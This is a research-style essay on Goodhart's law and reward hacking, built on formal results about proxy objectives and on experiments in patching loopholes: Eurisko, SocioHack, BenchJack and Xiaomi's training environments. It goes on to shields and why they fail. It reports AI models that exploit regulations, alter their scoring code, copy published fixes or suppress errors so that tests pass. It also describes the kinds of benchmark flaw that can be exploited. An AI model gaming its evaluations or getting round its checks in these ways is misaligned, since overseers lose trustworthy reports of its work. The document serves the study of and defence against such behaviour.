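The takeover is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, an idea popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the model, "permitted" is an excellent indicator of "safe" for a plan drawn at random, wrong once in a thousand times, but a poor one for the plan that an optimizer picks.

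*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that picks players by height alone won't necessarily get the best ones. If a plan's score is its true value plus independent noise, both standard normal, a plan that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. Selecting by score still helps, but by less than the score suggests, and designers can correct for the difference statistically.

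In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the agent out of the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. This is the gap model with $a > 1$. Among plans scoring above $x$, the ratio of gap plans to safe ones is $g\,e^{x(1-1/a)}$. With $a = 2$ and $g = 1/1000$, gap plans make up 1.2% of the plans that score above 5, 13% of those above 10, and 96% of those above 20. Learned reward models have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how strong optimization moves a language model toward outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The paper adds that an evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, so the score alone can't steer the model away from the fabrication.

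Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Prohibitions can fail in the same way. Armstrong's designers forbade breaking white vases, but haste caused the breakage, and the broken vases only happened to be white.

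The last case is adversarial Goodhart, in which adversaries try to game the chosen proxy (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). An agent that deliberately looks for gap plans doesn't sample them at their natural rate $g$, so the thresholds above would be far too high for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its models were probably not powerful enough to do this and warns that the trends it measured might break down for models that are. METR has since reported models that alter the code that scores them.

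Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* explains why these differences matter much more for a strong optimizer. A number drawn from a standard normal distribution has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (The essay's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds 4, because about 32 of the million do.

Garrabrant's other example is about small changes to the target. Someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With 10 draws, the number kept is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. The chance that it is near 1 rises to 93% with 1,000 draws, and with 10,000 it is near 0 only about once in a billion times. If the target is 0.501 instead, the odds are reversed. Two slightly different safety specifications could likewise be hard to tell apart in tests with a weak agent and still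 lead a strong one to opposite behavior.

### Formal results on proxy objectives

The gap model assumes a distribution of scores. Other results assume much less about the scores, and so conclude less about how often things go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy at all. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

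$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two functions.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable: the robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never prefers a worse set of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Treating rooms of different value as equal can also be harmless or not, depending on the values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that treats them as equal never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still prefers cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the kitchen alone,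 though the kitchen is now worth more than both together.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for the set of all policies, including those that choose randomly among actions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Suppose some other policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the proxy and 60% of the way by the true reward. If the coin picks the best policy 45% of the time, the resulting mixture scores higher than this policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Such a mixture exists whenever the two percentages differ for some policy.

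Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem, and a shield doesn't seem to either. An agent behind a shield can still choose among the remaining actions with any probabilities, so the same reasoning should apply to the smaller decision problem. For a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomize, some unhackable proxies are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies.

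This result establishes only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and an optimizer may never move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and emphasize that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Under their definition, a proxy can even be hackable because of a policy with a low proxy score and a very high true value, which an optimizer would be unlikely to find.

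In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an agent that optimizes a proxy mentioning fewer than $L$ of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. They prove that if the world settles at a final state under optimization, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the agent could reduce an unmentioned attribute further and use the freed resources on a mentioned one.

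Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. True utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources equally from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being are both 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

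In this version the floor at 0 limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss becomes arbitrarily large if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad, and it holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met. They also prove that an incomplete proxy can help for a while if it covers the attributes that currently matter most and the agent doesn't waste resources.

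*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) connects these results to the parameter $a$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it damages the goal. They prove that which one holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur; long tails favor Goodhart's law.

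Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound on the information that a fixed objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely, and they argue that this amount is impractically large in complex environments. Designers can patch any single failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The main theorem makes a strong independence assumption, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argues that the conclusion still holds. It also proves that limited optimization of an imperfect proxy can do better than none, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

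### When a loophole only has to cost more

People often present the case for worrying about loopholes as an exchange about a genie who grants wishes literally. One person proposes an objective, another finds a disastrous way to satisfy it, the first adds a constraint, and this repeats until the first person gives up. Skeptics object that this would justify despair only if the chance of disaster stayed high however many constraints people added, an assumption nobody in the exchange tests. If each loophole is much harder to use than the last, adding constraints looks more like ordinary debugging.

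Some constraints make a harmful plan far harder to carry out. For example, taking control of a factory town within a week and without injuring anyone is much harder than taking control of it by any means. If the constrained version requires much more capability, the first agents able to take over the town without the constraints will be unable to do it with them. The constraints don't have to make the harmful plan impossible. An agent that wants paperclips would seize control only as a means of making them, so it is enough that seizing control scores worse than running the factory.

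The skeptics also suggest specific constraints. With a bounded goal, such as a fixed number of paperclips, an agent that has a working factory gains nothing from conquest. A deadline rules out plans that require years of hidden preparation. If the agent loses all its reward when it causes a death, it has to avoid all fatal accidents as well as deliberate killing. Each constraint has loopholes by itself, but one can close loopholes in another. For instance, a machine that keeps running after the deadline might evade the time limit, but it would probably still cause a death.

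All of this fits into the gap model. Suppose a constraint takes $k$ points off the score of every gap plan, either as a penalty or because the plan is harder to carry out. The best gap score is then about $a\ln(ng) - k$, and for $a > 1$ the gap overtakes at

$$n > g^{-a/(a-1)}\, e^{k/(a-1)}.$$

With $k = 10$ (ten times the average score of a safe plan) and a gap share of 1 in 1,000, the effect depends heavily on $a$. If $a = 2$, the threshold rises from a million plans to about 22 billion. If $a = 1.25$, it rises from $10^{15}$ to about $2 \times 10^{32}$, which is probably out of reach for any search. If $a = 1$, there is no threshold, and the chance of ending in the gap falls to about 1 in 22 million and stays there. The skeptics are right in that case, because the loopholes remain but the optimizer almost never uses them.

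Bounded goals work in the model too, if the bound is modest. Gap plans make up 1.2% of the plans that score at least 5, so an agent that stops at the first such plan has a 1.2% chance of ending in the gap, however many plans it could have examined. If it has to reach 20, the chance is 96%. A bound therefore helps mainly when ordinary plans can reach it. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans instead of taking the best, rely on the same fact. A bound gives less protection if the agent maximizes its probability of meeting it, because the agent can always look for a plan that makes success slightly more certain.

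The pessimists are right about an agent whose search keeps expanding under fixed constraints when harmful plans have the longer upper tail. A fixed cost then only delays the takeover by harmful plans. If the effective number of plans grew tenfold each year, an illustrative rate, a cost of 10 would delay the takeover by about four years with $a = 2$ and about 17 years with $a = 1.25$. The delay may be useful, particularly if people use it to change the constraints.

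Constraints can also lower the scores of safe plans. If a deadline takes 10 points off the harmful plans and 8 off the intended one, the harmful plans lose only 2 points relative to the intended plan. This problem is small for making paperclips, where the harmful steps have little to do with the useful ones. It is larger for long projects, which need some of the same planning and resources as a harmful plan.

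The penalty $k$ applies only to plans that the constraint detects. An agent that can alter the clock its deadline depends on incurs no penalty for taking extra time, and a harmful plan that causes no recorded death avoids the penalty for deaths. These plans belong to a smaller gap with its own share and its own $a$, and the original inequality applies to them again.

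## Loopholes in the specification and what patching does to them

The gap model assumes the rules stay fixed. In practice, designers change the rules after they see an exploit, and Yudkowsky predicts that the agent will then move to a similar exploit that the new rules don't quite cover. Researchers and game organizers have gone through this cycle several times. Sometimes it ended within a few rounds, and sometimes new exploits were still appearing when the work stopped.

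### Eurisko and the tournament rules

An early case comes from a wargame. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new ideas in eight domains, including the design of naval fleets. Eurisko kept a ranked list of tasks for each domain. It worked on the top task using whichever heuristics (if-then rules of thumb about what to try next) seemed relevant, then reviewed the result. It could also build new heuristics from old ones.

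In Trillion Credit Squadron, players design fleets of spaceships under about two hundred pages of rules on cost and performance, then fight each other. Lenat gave Eurisko the rules, some starting heuristics and a program that simulated a battle between two fleets. The resulting fleet won the 1981 tournament.

The rules made each player keep a minimum share of the fleet's tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led Lenat to consider using warships as the tenders. Whenever a front-line ship took moderate damage, it traded places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this maneuver, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of battles, when little besides tenders was left. The tournament directors disliked how powerful this design was and made the exchange slower from 1982 on.

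Lenat reported that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not lower the whole fleet's agility. This looks nothing like the original tactic of trading places with a tender, but both remove a damaged ship before it burdens the others, which was much of the original tactic's value.

Doug Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted about fifteen changes after the 1981 season. One creates a safe area behind the lines. Ships there need four turns to return to the battle, and on the way they come under fire and can't shoot back. This looks like the change that Lenat describes, although the draft never mentions Eurisko.

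The draft also shows human players doing what Yudkowsky expects of an optimizer. The game limited the number of pilots, and players tried to get around the limit with robot pilots. A rule against robots already existed, and Housman proposed making it more specific. Another change removes an advantage that designers had gained by grouping many weapons into a single battery, but ships under 500 tons are exempt and keep the advantage. A reviewer of the draft noticed that a proposed rule about concentrated fire might let players hide huge warships between two small fighters.

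Eurisko is a suggestive case but a poor experiment. The rules changed in other ways between tournaments, and *Hobby Pages* (2025), a wargaming blog, notes that the organizers also seem to have raised the permitted technology level each year. It adds that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar fleet, which suggests that a person could have found the winning design without Eurisko. Lenat also played a large part in the search. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum discussion, reports that he credited 60% of the result to himself and 40% to the program.

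The tournament directors were also rewriting a game, and a new rule can give players options they did not have before. A pure prohibition can't do this, because it only removes plans from the permitted set.

### Patching simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated the whole cycle. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments in which a language model plays an actor under some regulation, such as a company that wants to delay competition from generic drugs. Three kinds of environment make up the set:

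- The 32 historical environments come from real regulations whose loopholes became public and which lawmakers, courts or companies later amended. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key.
- In the 20 synthetic environments, a language model wrote the rules around a planted loophole, and human annotators refined them.
- The 20 fictional environments are the synthetic ones moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, with the same rules and scoring.

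Each environment has a list of possible actions and rules for what each action does to the simulated world. The policy, which is the model in training, sees only the regulation, the scoring rubric and the patches so far, not the actions or rules. In each round it writes six strategies in plain language, and a second language model, the simulator, translates each strategy into actions, works out their effects and computes a score. The system then writes a new prohibition for each successful exploit and adds it to the next prompt.

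The training reward for a strategy is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it breaks a patch or is malformed,} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far,} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it is valid and sets a new best score,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$, between 0 and 1, is its rank by score among the strategies of that round. Nobody tells the policy to look for loopholes. The same model often refuses when a prompt bluntly asks it to find one, but it almost never refuses during this training, because the task looks like ordinary score maximization.

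Training lasted ten rounds and produced 60 strategies per environment. Liu and colleagues measure recall, the share of the known amendments that correspond to at least one strategy the model found. They compare reinforcement learning with three other ways of using 60 attempts with the same model. Best-of-N sampling generates all 60 at once without showing the model any patches. Repeated prompting shows the model the growing list of patches but never changes its weights. Evolutionary search combines and mutates the highest-scoring strategies.

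| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

(Precision is the share of a method's strategies that match some known amendment.)

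Reinforcement learning performed best on the historical environments, but best-of-N recovered more than half of the amendments without patches or learning, so the original model could already generate most of these loopholes. On the planted loopholes, reinforcement learning had no clear lead, and in the fictional worlds it scored 8.5 points below best-of-N.

The comparison with repeated prompting bears more directly on patching, because both methods received the patches but only one changed the model. On the historical environments, the unchanged model recovered 11 points less than best-of-N, so the list of prohibitions seems to have hampered it. The model that kept learning recovered 18 points more than the unchanged one. This fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, since patches written for an earlier version of the agent should restrict a static agent more than an improving one.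 But the gap between the learning and unchanged models shrinks to about 5 points on the synthetic environments and 1 point on the fictional ones, so it may depend on the agent having many distinct loopholes to move between.

Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative term in the scoring rubrics by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly flat, and at 20 times the normal penalty the model still recovered most of the historical loopholes. Most of these loopholes presumably avoid the penalized outcomes altogether, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. In the four-state chain, by contrast, the penalty failed because it was too small to outweigh the gain.

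### What happened over a hundred rounds

The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
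| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

(Rounds count from 0.)

Liu and colleagues interpret this as an endless race between exploits and patches, because the model kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds. But in the table, the highest scores came fairly early in most environments and later strategies earned less, so the patches did make exploitation less rewarding. By the last round, almost no strategies passed. (If each round still had six strategies, the 17% pass rate for airline tickets represents just one.) This could mean that the patches had closed the loopholes, or that a list of up to 58 prohibitions had become so restrictive that honest strategies broke it as well.

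The late peaks are more troubling. The patches only remove strategies, so the best strategy in round 50 of the procurement environment was already permitted in round 0, but the model took 50 rounds of training to find it. In three of the five environments, the highest score came after round 9, where the main experiment stopped, so a ten-round test would have missed the most rewarding strategy. Noise in the simulator could account for some of this. The last step of Yudkowsky's happiness example depends on a late discovery of this kind.

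Some exploits in the drug-patent and credit-card environments survived patching because later strategies kept their structure and changed the wording to comply with the new text. Many of the generated patches prohibited the visible way of earning points but left the underlying weakness in place. The later strategies often scored low, so they weren't necessarily doing much harm.

The researchers also estimated how many independent patches are needed to close each loophole fully. A language model identified the weakness behind each strategy and listed the separate rules required to remove it. The average number of rules was about the same for reinforcement learning as for evolutionary search. In a second test, the researchers pooled the strategies from all the methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. The loopholes from reinforcement learning lasted much longer, while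 many from evolutionary search that had looked independent were closed together as the shared patches accumulated. The training loop writes only one patch per exploit, so any loophole that needs several remains partly open after its own patch.

### How much the simulation can show

A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the regulated world, writes the patches and classifies whether a strategy matches a known amendment. Liu and colleagues checked parts of this against human judgment. The model's label matched the human label on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, higher than the 83% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. Annotators also reviewed the simulator's translation of 64 strategies into actions. They accepted it in 89.8% of individual judgments, but both annotators accepted it for only 81.2% of strategies.

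They also tested whether the policy had simply learned what the simulator rewards, by showing the model pairs of strategies written for the same prompt and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely above chance, and its answer depended heavily on which strategy came first. This makes it less likely that the exploits are artifacts of the simulator, though a policy can learn to produce text that scores well without being able to tell which of two texts would score higher.

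Judging whether a strategy complies with the patches requires interpreting language. A strategy that survives by echoing the patch's wording may have found a real gap in the rule, or it may have fooled the reader in a way that would not fool a careful official. In shield terms, the second case is a misreading of the situation, and a better reader would fix it without any change to the rule. The policy model can't serve as that reader, because it flagged only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative when asked to review them.

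Another weakness of the historical environments is that the models had probably read about these loopholes before training began. In the environment for the US law on generic drugs, the patches appeared in nearly the same order as the real reforms: a limit enacted in 2003, then a restriction from a 2013 Supreme Court case, and then measures that were still proposals in Congress in 2026. The model may have rediscovered this order through search, or it may have learned it from text about the reforms. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model still recovered about half of the planted loopholes in the fictional worlds, which remove the familiar names.

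Recall can also overstate how many separate strategies the model found. A single airline-ticket strategy combined several independent weaknesses and matched nine of the ten later amendments.

SocioHack always rewards a valid strategy more for beating its rivals in the same round, and more again for setting a record, so even a good honest plan leaves an incentive to keep searching. The researchers also chose or built every environment to contain at least one loophole. SocioHack therefore provides evidence about what happens to known-defective rules under sustained pressure, but not about how often rules are defective. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism and warn against concluding from the failure of their defenses that no defense can work.

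### Patching benchmarks

Software evaluations allow a cleaner test, because people can change the system as well as the text of a rule. An agent benchmark gives an AI agent a set of tasks and scores the results automatically. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It maps how the benchmark computes its scores, scans for known kinds of flaw, and builds a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent taking the benchmark normally.

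The scan follows a list of eight kinds of flaw the researchers drew from past incidents. These flaws include running the agent and the scoring code in the same environment, leaving the answers where the agent can read them, executing text the agent supplies, and trusting results the agent could have altered. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned credit for nearly every task on nine of them.

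Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit, and ran BenchJack again. The original exploits now scored almost nothing, but in the new search the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. The others, including the widely used coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly hackable.

This is the most direct test of Yudkowsky's prediction among these experiments. The patches blocked the exploits that prompted them, but on six of ten benchmarks BenchJack soon found a replacement that worked on most of the same tasks. The experiment tests only whether such replacements exist, because BenchJack was instructed to cheat. An ordinary agent might do the task honestly even if an exploit were available.

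The researchers repeated the cycle on the four benchmarks that had responded well. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round and was below 10% after three. It reached zero for WebArena, which tests web navigation, and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. The other two were AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Wang and colleagues describe the fall as starting from near 100%, which slightly overstates the figure for AgentBench, where the first exploit covered less than 90% of the tasks.

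The researchers continued with these four benchmarks because the first patch had already worked on them. The results therefore show that further patching can close the remaining loopholes where the first patch worked, but they give no reason to expect the same on the other six benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The benchmarks whose loopholes stayed closed tended to isolate the agent from the scoring code, score deterministically, and accept results only in a fixed format. In the worst cases, the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, so a patch can protect one file or function while the agent can still reach everything around it. Fixing this means moving the evaluator out of that process, which amounts to a redesign.

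The kind of flaw does not by itself predict whether patching will work. The main flaw in both OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified was trusting results that the agent could have altered. Three rounds of patches completely closed the loopholes in OSWorld, but SWE-bench Verified remained exploitable after its patch. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws caused most of the damage. Shared environments were a less common flaw than careless input handling, but they usually exposed every task.

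Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both attacked and defended the benchmark. A rate of zero therefore means that this agent, guided by this list of eight patterns, found no more flaws. Unlike an ordinary test-taker, it could read the benchmark's source code, but it could still have missed a kind of flaw that the list does not cover.

### Patching a training environment

Loopholes matter more when the scores are used for training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a patching loop that the electronics company Xiaomi ran before training its MiMo-V2.6 models. In many of the training tasks, the model has to fix a bug in a software project, and its fix is checked with tests. In early experiments, the models often looked for the published fix and copied it, which passed the tests without the model having worked out the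 repair.

Xiaomi first cleaned the environments by removing leftover build files, caches and project history that could reveal a solution, and by cutting off network access to places where the fix was available. A separate agent then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits, starting from known examples and also looking for new ones. It found many that had not come up in training and that the cleaning had missed.

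After each search, the engineers tightened the environments and ran the agent again. Later searches repeatedly exposed further weaknesses, so here too the first patches left nearby exploits open. The engineers stopped when the agent could find no exploit in any environment.

Xiaomi kept auditing the model's behavior because the model changes during training and might find shortcuts that the search agent had missed. A grading agent also set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as cheating. Such attempts stayed below 2% of the total throughout training for both versions of the model.

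That rate is low, but Xiaomi reports it as below 2%, not as zero. A training step involves 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts, so just under 2% of all attempts would be nearly 500 confirmed cases per step. The figure also excludes any cheating the grader missed. Xiaomi used several measures at once, including training examples in which the model corrects its own attempts at cheating, so it is unknown how much of the result came from the patching loop.

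A separate comparison by Xiaomi also fits the argument well. Models trained without the grading agent increasingly adopted habits that made tests more likely to pass but made the code worse, such as suppressing errors or relaxing checks. A ban on copying permits these habits, and they are rewarded for the same reason copying was, because the model gets credit for passing the tests however it does so. Xiaomi did not test whether closing the copying routes caused the habits, so the connection is only plausible.

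### When patching converges

Every prohibition removes at least the plan that prompted it, so if an agent has finitely many possible plans, patching must eventually end. The number of patches needed still matters in practice, because the agent may have an enormous number of plans, and the patches may rule out all the useful plans before they rule out all the harmful ones.

Removing a weakness blocks every plan that exploits it, whereas prohibiting one of 1,000 such plans leaves the other 999 available. The designers in Armstrong's example patched the color of the vase, so they needed a new rule for each new color. Moving a benchmark's scoring code out of the agent's environment blocks every exploit that depends on the agent and the code sharing an environment, including those nobody has thought of.

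SocioHack's patches could never do this, because each one was a sentence that the system added to the prompt, which left the simulated world unchanged. Its evidence for non-convergence therefore mostly concerns written prohibitions. Many real constraints on AI systems are written prohibitions, though, including instructions in a prompt.

A shield with an accurate environment model blocks every route to a forbidden state, however unusual, but it helps only with harms that the specification covers.

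Yudkowsky's second precondition was a domain too complicated for the designers to know all the relevant neighboring strategies. Benchmarks often don't meet it, because an agent can influence its score only through certain channels, such as the files it can write and the data the evaluator reads, and someone with the source code can list them. Wang and colleagues reduced this listing to a checklist of 30 questions.

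Xiaomi's network restrictions avoid the need to list every website that might contain a published fix. Such a list would probably miss some, but cutting the environment off from the network blocks them all with one rule. This works because the task doesn't need the network. For a task that does, the designers would have to decide which connections to allow, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

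In SocioHack, recall leveled off after far fewer discoveries for planted loopholes than for real regulations. Each synthetic or fictional environment concentrates on one or two weaknesses, while a real regulation interacts with many other rules. Even the historical answer key covers only the loopholes that regulators noticed, and 12.8% of the distinct strategies from reinforcement learning matched nothing in it. Some of these strategies are probably new loopholes and others nonsense.

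A rule that blocks everything has no loopholes, so a falling rate of exploitation can mean that the patches are working or that they are blocking legitimate solutions too. By the gap inequality, removing good safe plans can even make a harmful plan the best one left. Xiaomi checked for both loopholes and overly strict tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent flagged passing solutions that looked wrong to it and failing solutions that looked right.

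**The strength of the search.** The hardest condition to verify is that the search used in testing was at least as good as the agent that will face the rules. Some arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a failed search can be. If a searcher finds an exploit with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it finds none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

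So 300 attempts without success are good evidence only that $p$ is below about 1%. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts, 300 attempts would miss it 97% of the time. Training at Xiaomi's scale, with 25,000 attempts per step, would have about a 92% chance of finding it in a single step if the same exploit worked in every environment. Reinforcement learning would then make it more common.

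More testing solves this problem. Testers can also improve the odds by giving the searcher advantages that the later agent will lack, such as BenchJack's access to the source code or Xiaomi's list of known exploits. The biggest advantage is probably an instruction to cheat, because an agent that is only pursuing a high score will spend most of its attempts on legitimate solutions.

If a tester cannot conceive of an exploit, its $p$ is zero and more attempts will not help, but a more capable agent's $p$ may be above zero. The late peaks in SocioHack are a small-scale example, because the same model found strategies after dozens of rounds of training that it had not found at the start.

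## Errors in the environment model behind a shield

A shield with a well-written rule can still allow a violation if its environment model wrongly predicts that an action complies. Patching the rule doesn't help, because the rule already forbids the outcome. For example, the tank's specification forbids overflow, but the shield allows the valve to open at 93 liters only because its model assumes an inflow of at most 2 liters per second. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 liters per second, the tank could reach 102 liters before the valve was allowed to close.

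The models of Alshiekh and colleagues list only what can and can't happen, so the dangerous mistake is to leave out something that does happen. A probabilistic shield can also fail by underestimating how often a listed event happens.

### When the environment departs from the model

The designers of a safety game have to decide what happens when an observation contradicts the model. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment model is an automaton with its own error state, which it enters after an observation that the model rules out. The positions that count as safe, written as pairs of a specification state and a model state, are

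$$(F \times Q_M) \cup \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big),$$

where $Q$ and $Q_M$ are the states of the specification and model automata, and $F$ and $F_M$ are the states of each that are not errors. The part before the union sign contains the positions where the rule is intact. The part after it contains every position where the environment has left the model, whatever has happened to the rule. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all of the latter into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins.

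In the surge example, the first label that contradicts the model is "above 99 liters", which is also the label for an overflow. Both automata enter their error states in the same second, so the overflow counts as a win for the system in the game. After that the shield allows everything, because every action from the paradise state leads to another winning position.

Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that conform to the model, and they treat a departure from it as evidence that the model is wrong. The environment player may pick any observation at any time, including impossible ones, such as a half-full tank that overflows within a second. If these counted as losses for the shield, the environment could always win, and the shield would have no safe actions to offer.

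Engineers could use that evidence to trigger an alarm or a safe stop instead of unlocking every action. But they would see only the departures that the labels reveal. They would miss a surge that leaves the tank at 98 liters instead of 96, for example, because both levels have the label "1 to 99".

Many experiments can't reveal errors in the environment model. The software by Pranger and Könighofer, for example, generates the model from the simulated environment with one function call, so the two match by construction, and the user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. Their shielded agents had few accidents on slippery ground beside lava, while an unshielded agent kept having them throughout training. This is good evidence that the shield works when the model matches the world.

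### Shields that look only a few steps ahead

The winning-region calculation covers an unlimited number of future steps, so it catches a violation however late it occurs. In large environments this often takes too much computation, so some shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead. Even with a perfect model, these shields can allow an action whose harm occurs after the last step they check.

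Suppose the tank's shield looked only two seconds ahead. Opening the valve at 94 liters could bring the level to 98 within two seconds, so the shield would allow it. One second later the tank might hold 96 liters. Leaving the valve open could then bring the level to 100, and closing it would immediately break the three-second rule, so the shield would have no safe action left. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, state more generally that a shield of this kind can fail whenever an action causes a violation more steps later than the shield looks ahead.

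*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) isolates the effect, because its shield uses the game program itself to predict what will happen. With a lookahead of five steps, the shield made two trained agents fully satisfy the rules whose violations come soon after the mistake. But the number of action sequences to check grows exponentially with the lookahead. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 sequences for five steps and about $10^{30}$ for 50 steps. One rule in Bowling would need a lookahead of hundreds of frames.

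*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) extends the lookahead with safety critics, learned estimates of the danger beyond the simulated steps. This takes less compute than simulating more steps, but the shield also depends on how accurate those estimates are.

An agent can learn to prefer a route whose danger lies too far ahead for the shield to block it. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues test an environment in which the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk at each step of slipping into an unsafe state.

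| Shield's lookahead (steps) | Reward, two roads | Unsafe episodes, two roads | Reward, gravity well | Unsafe episodes, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the two-road figures match those of an agent with no shield. These are averages over 100 repetitions, so the agents apparently learned to take the risky road every time. In the other environment, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the risk falls gradually as the lookahead grows. The remaining three environments showed little effect. In one of them, episodes end after 20 steps, so a lookahead longer than that detects no additional risk.

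### When model errors coincide with reward

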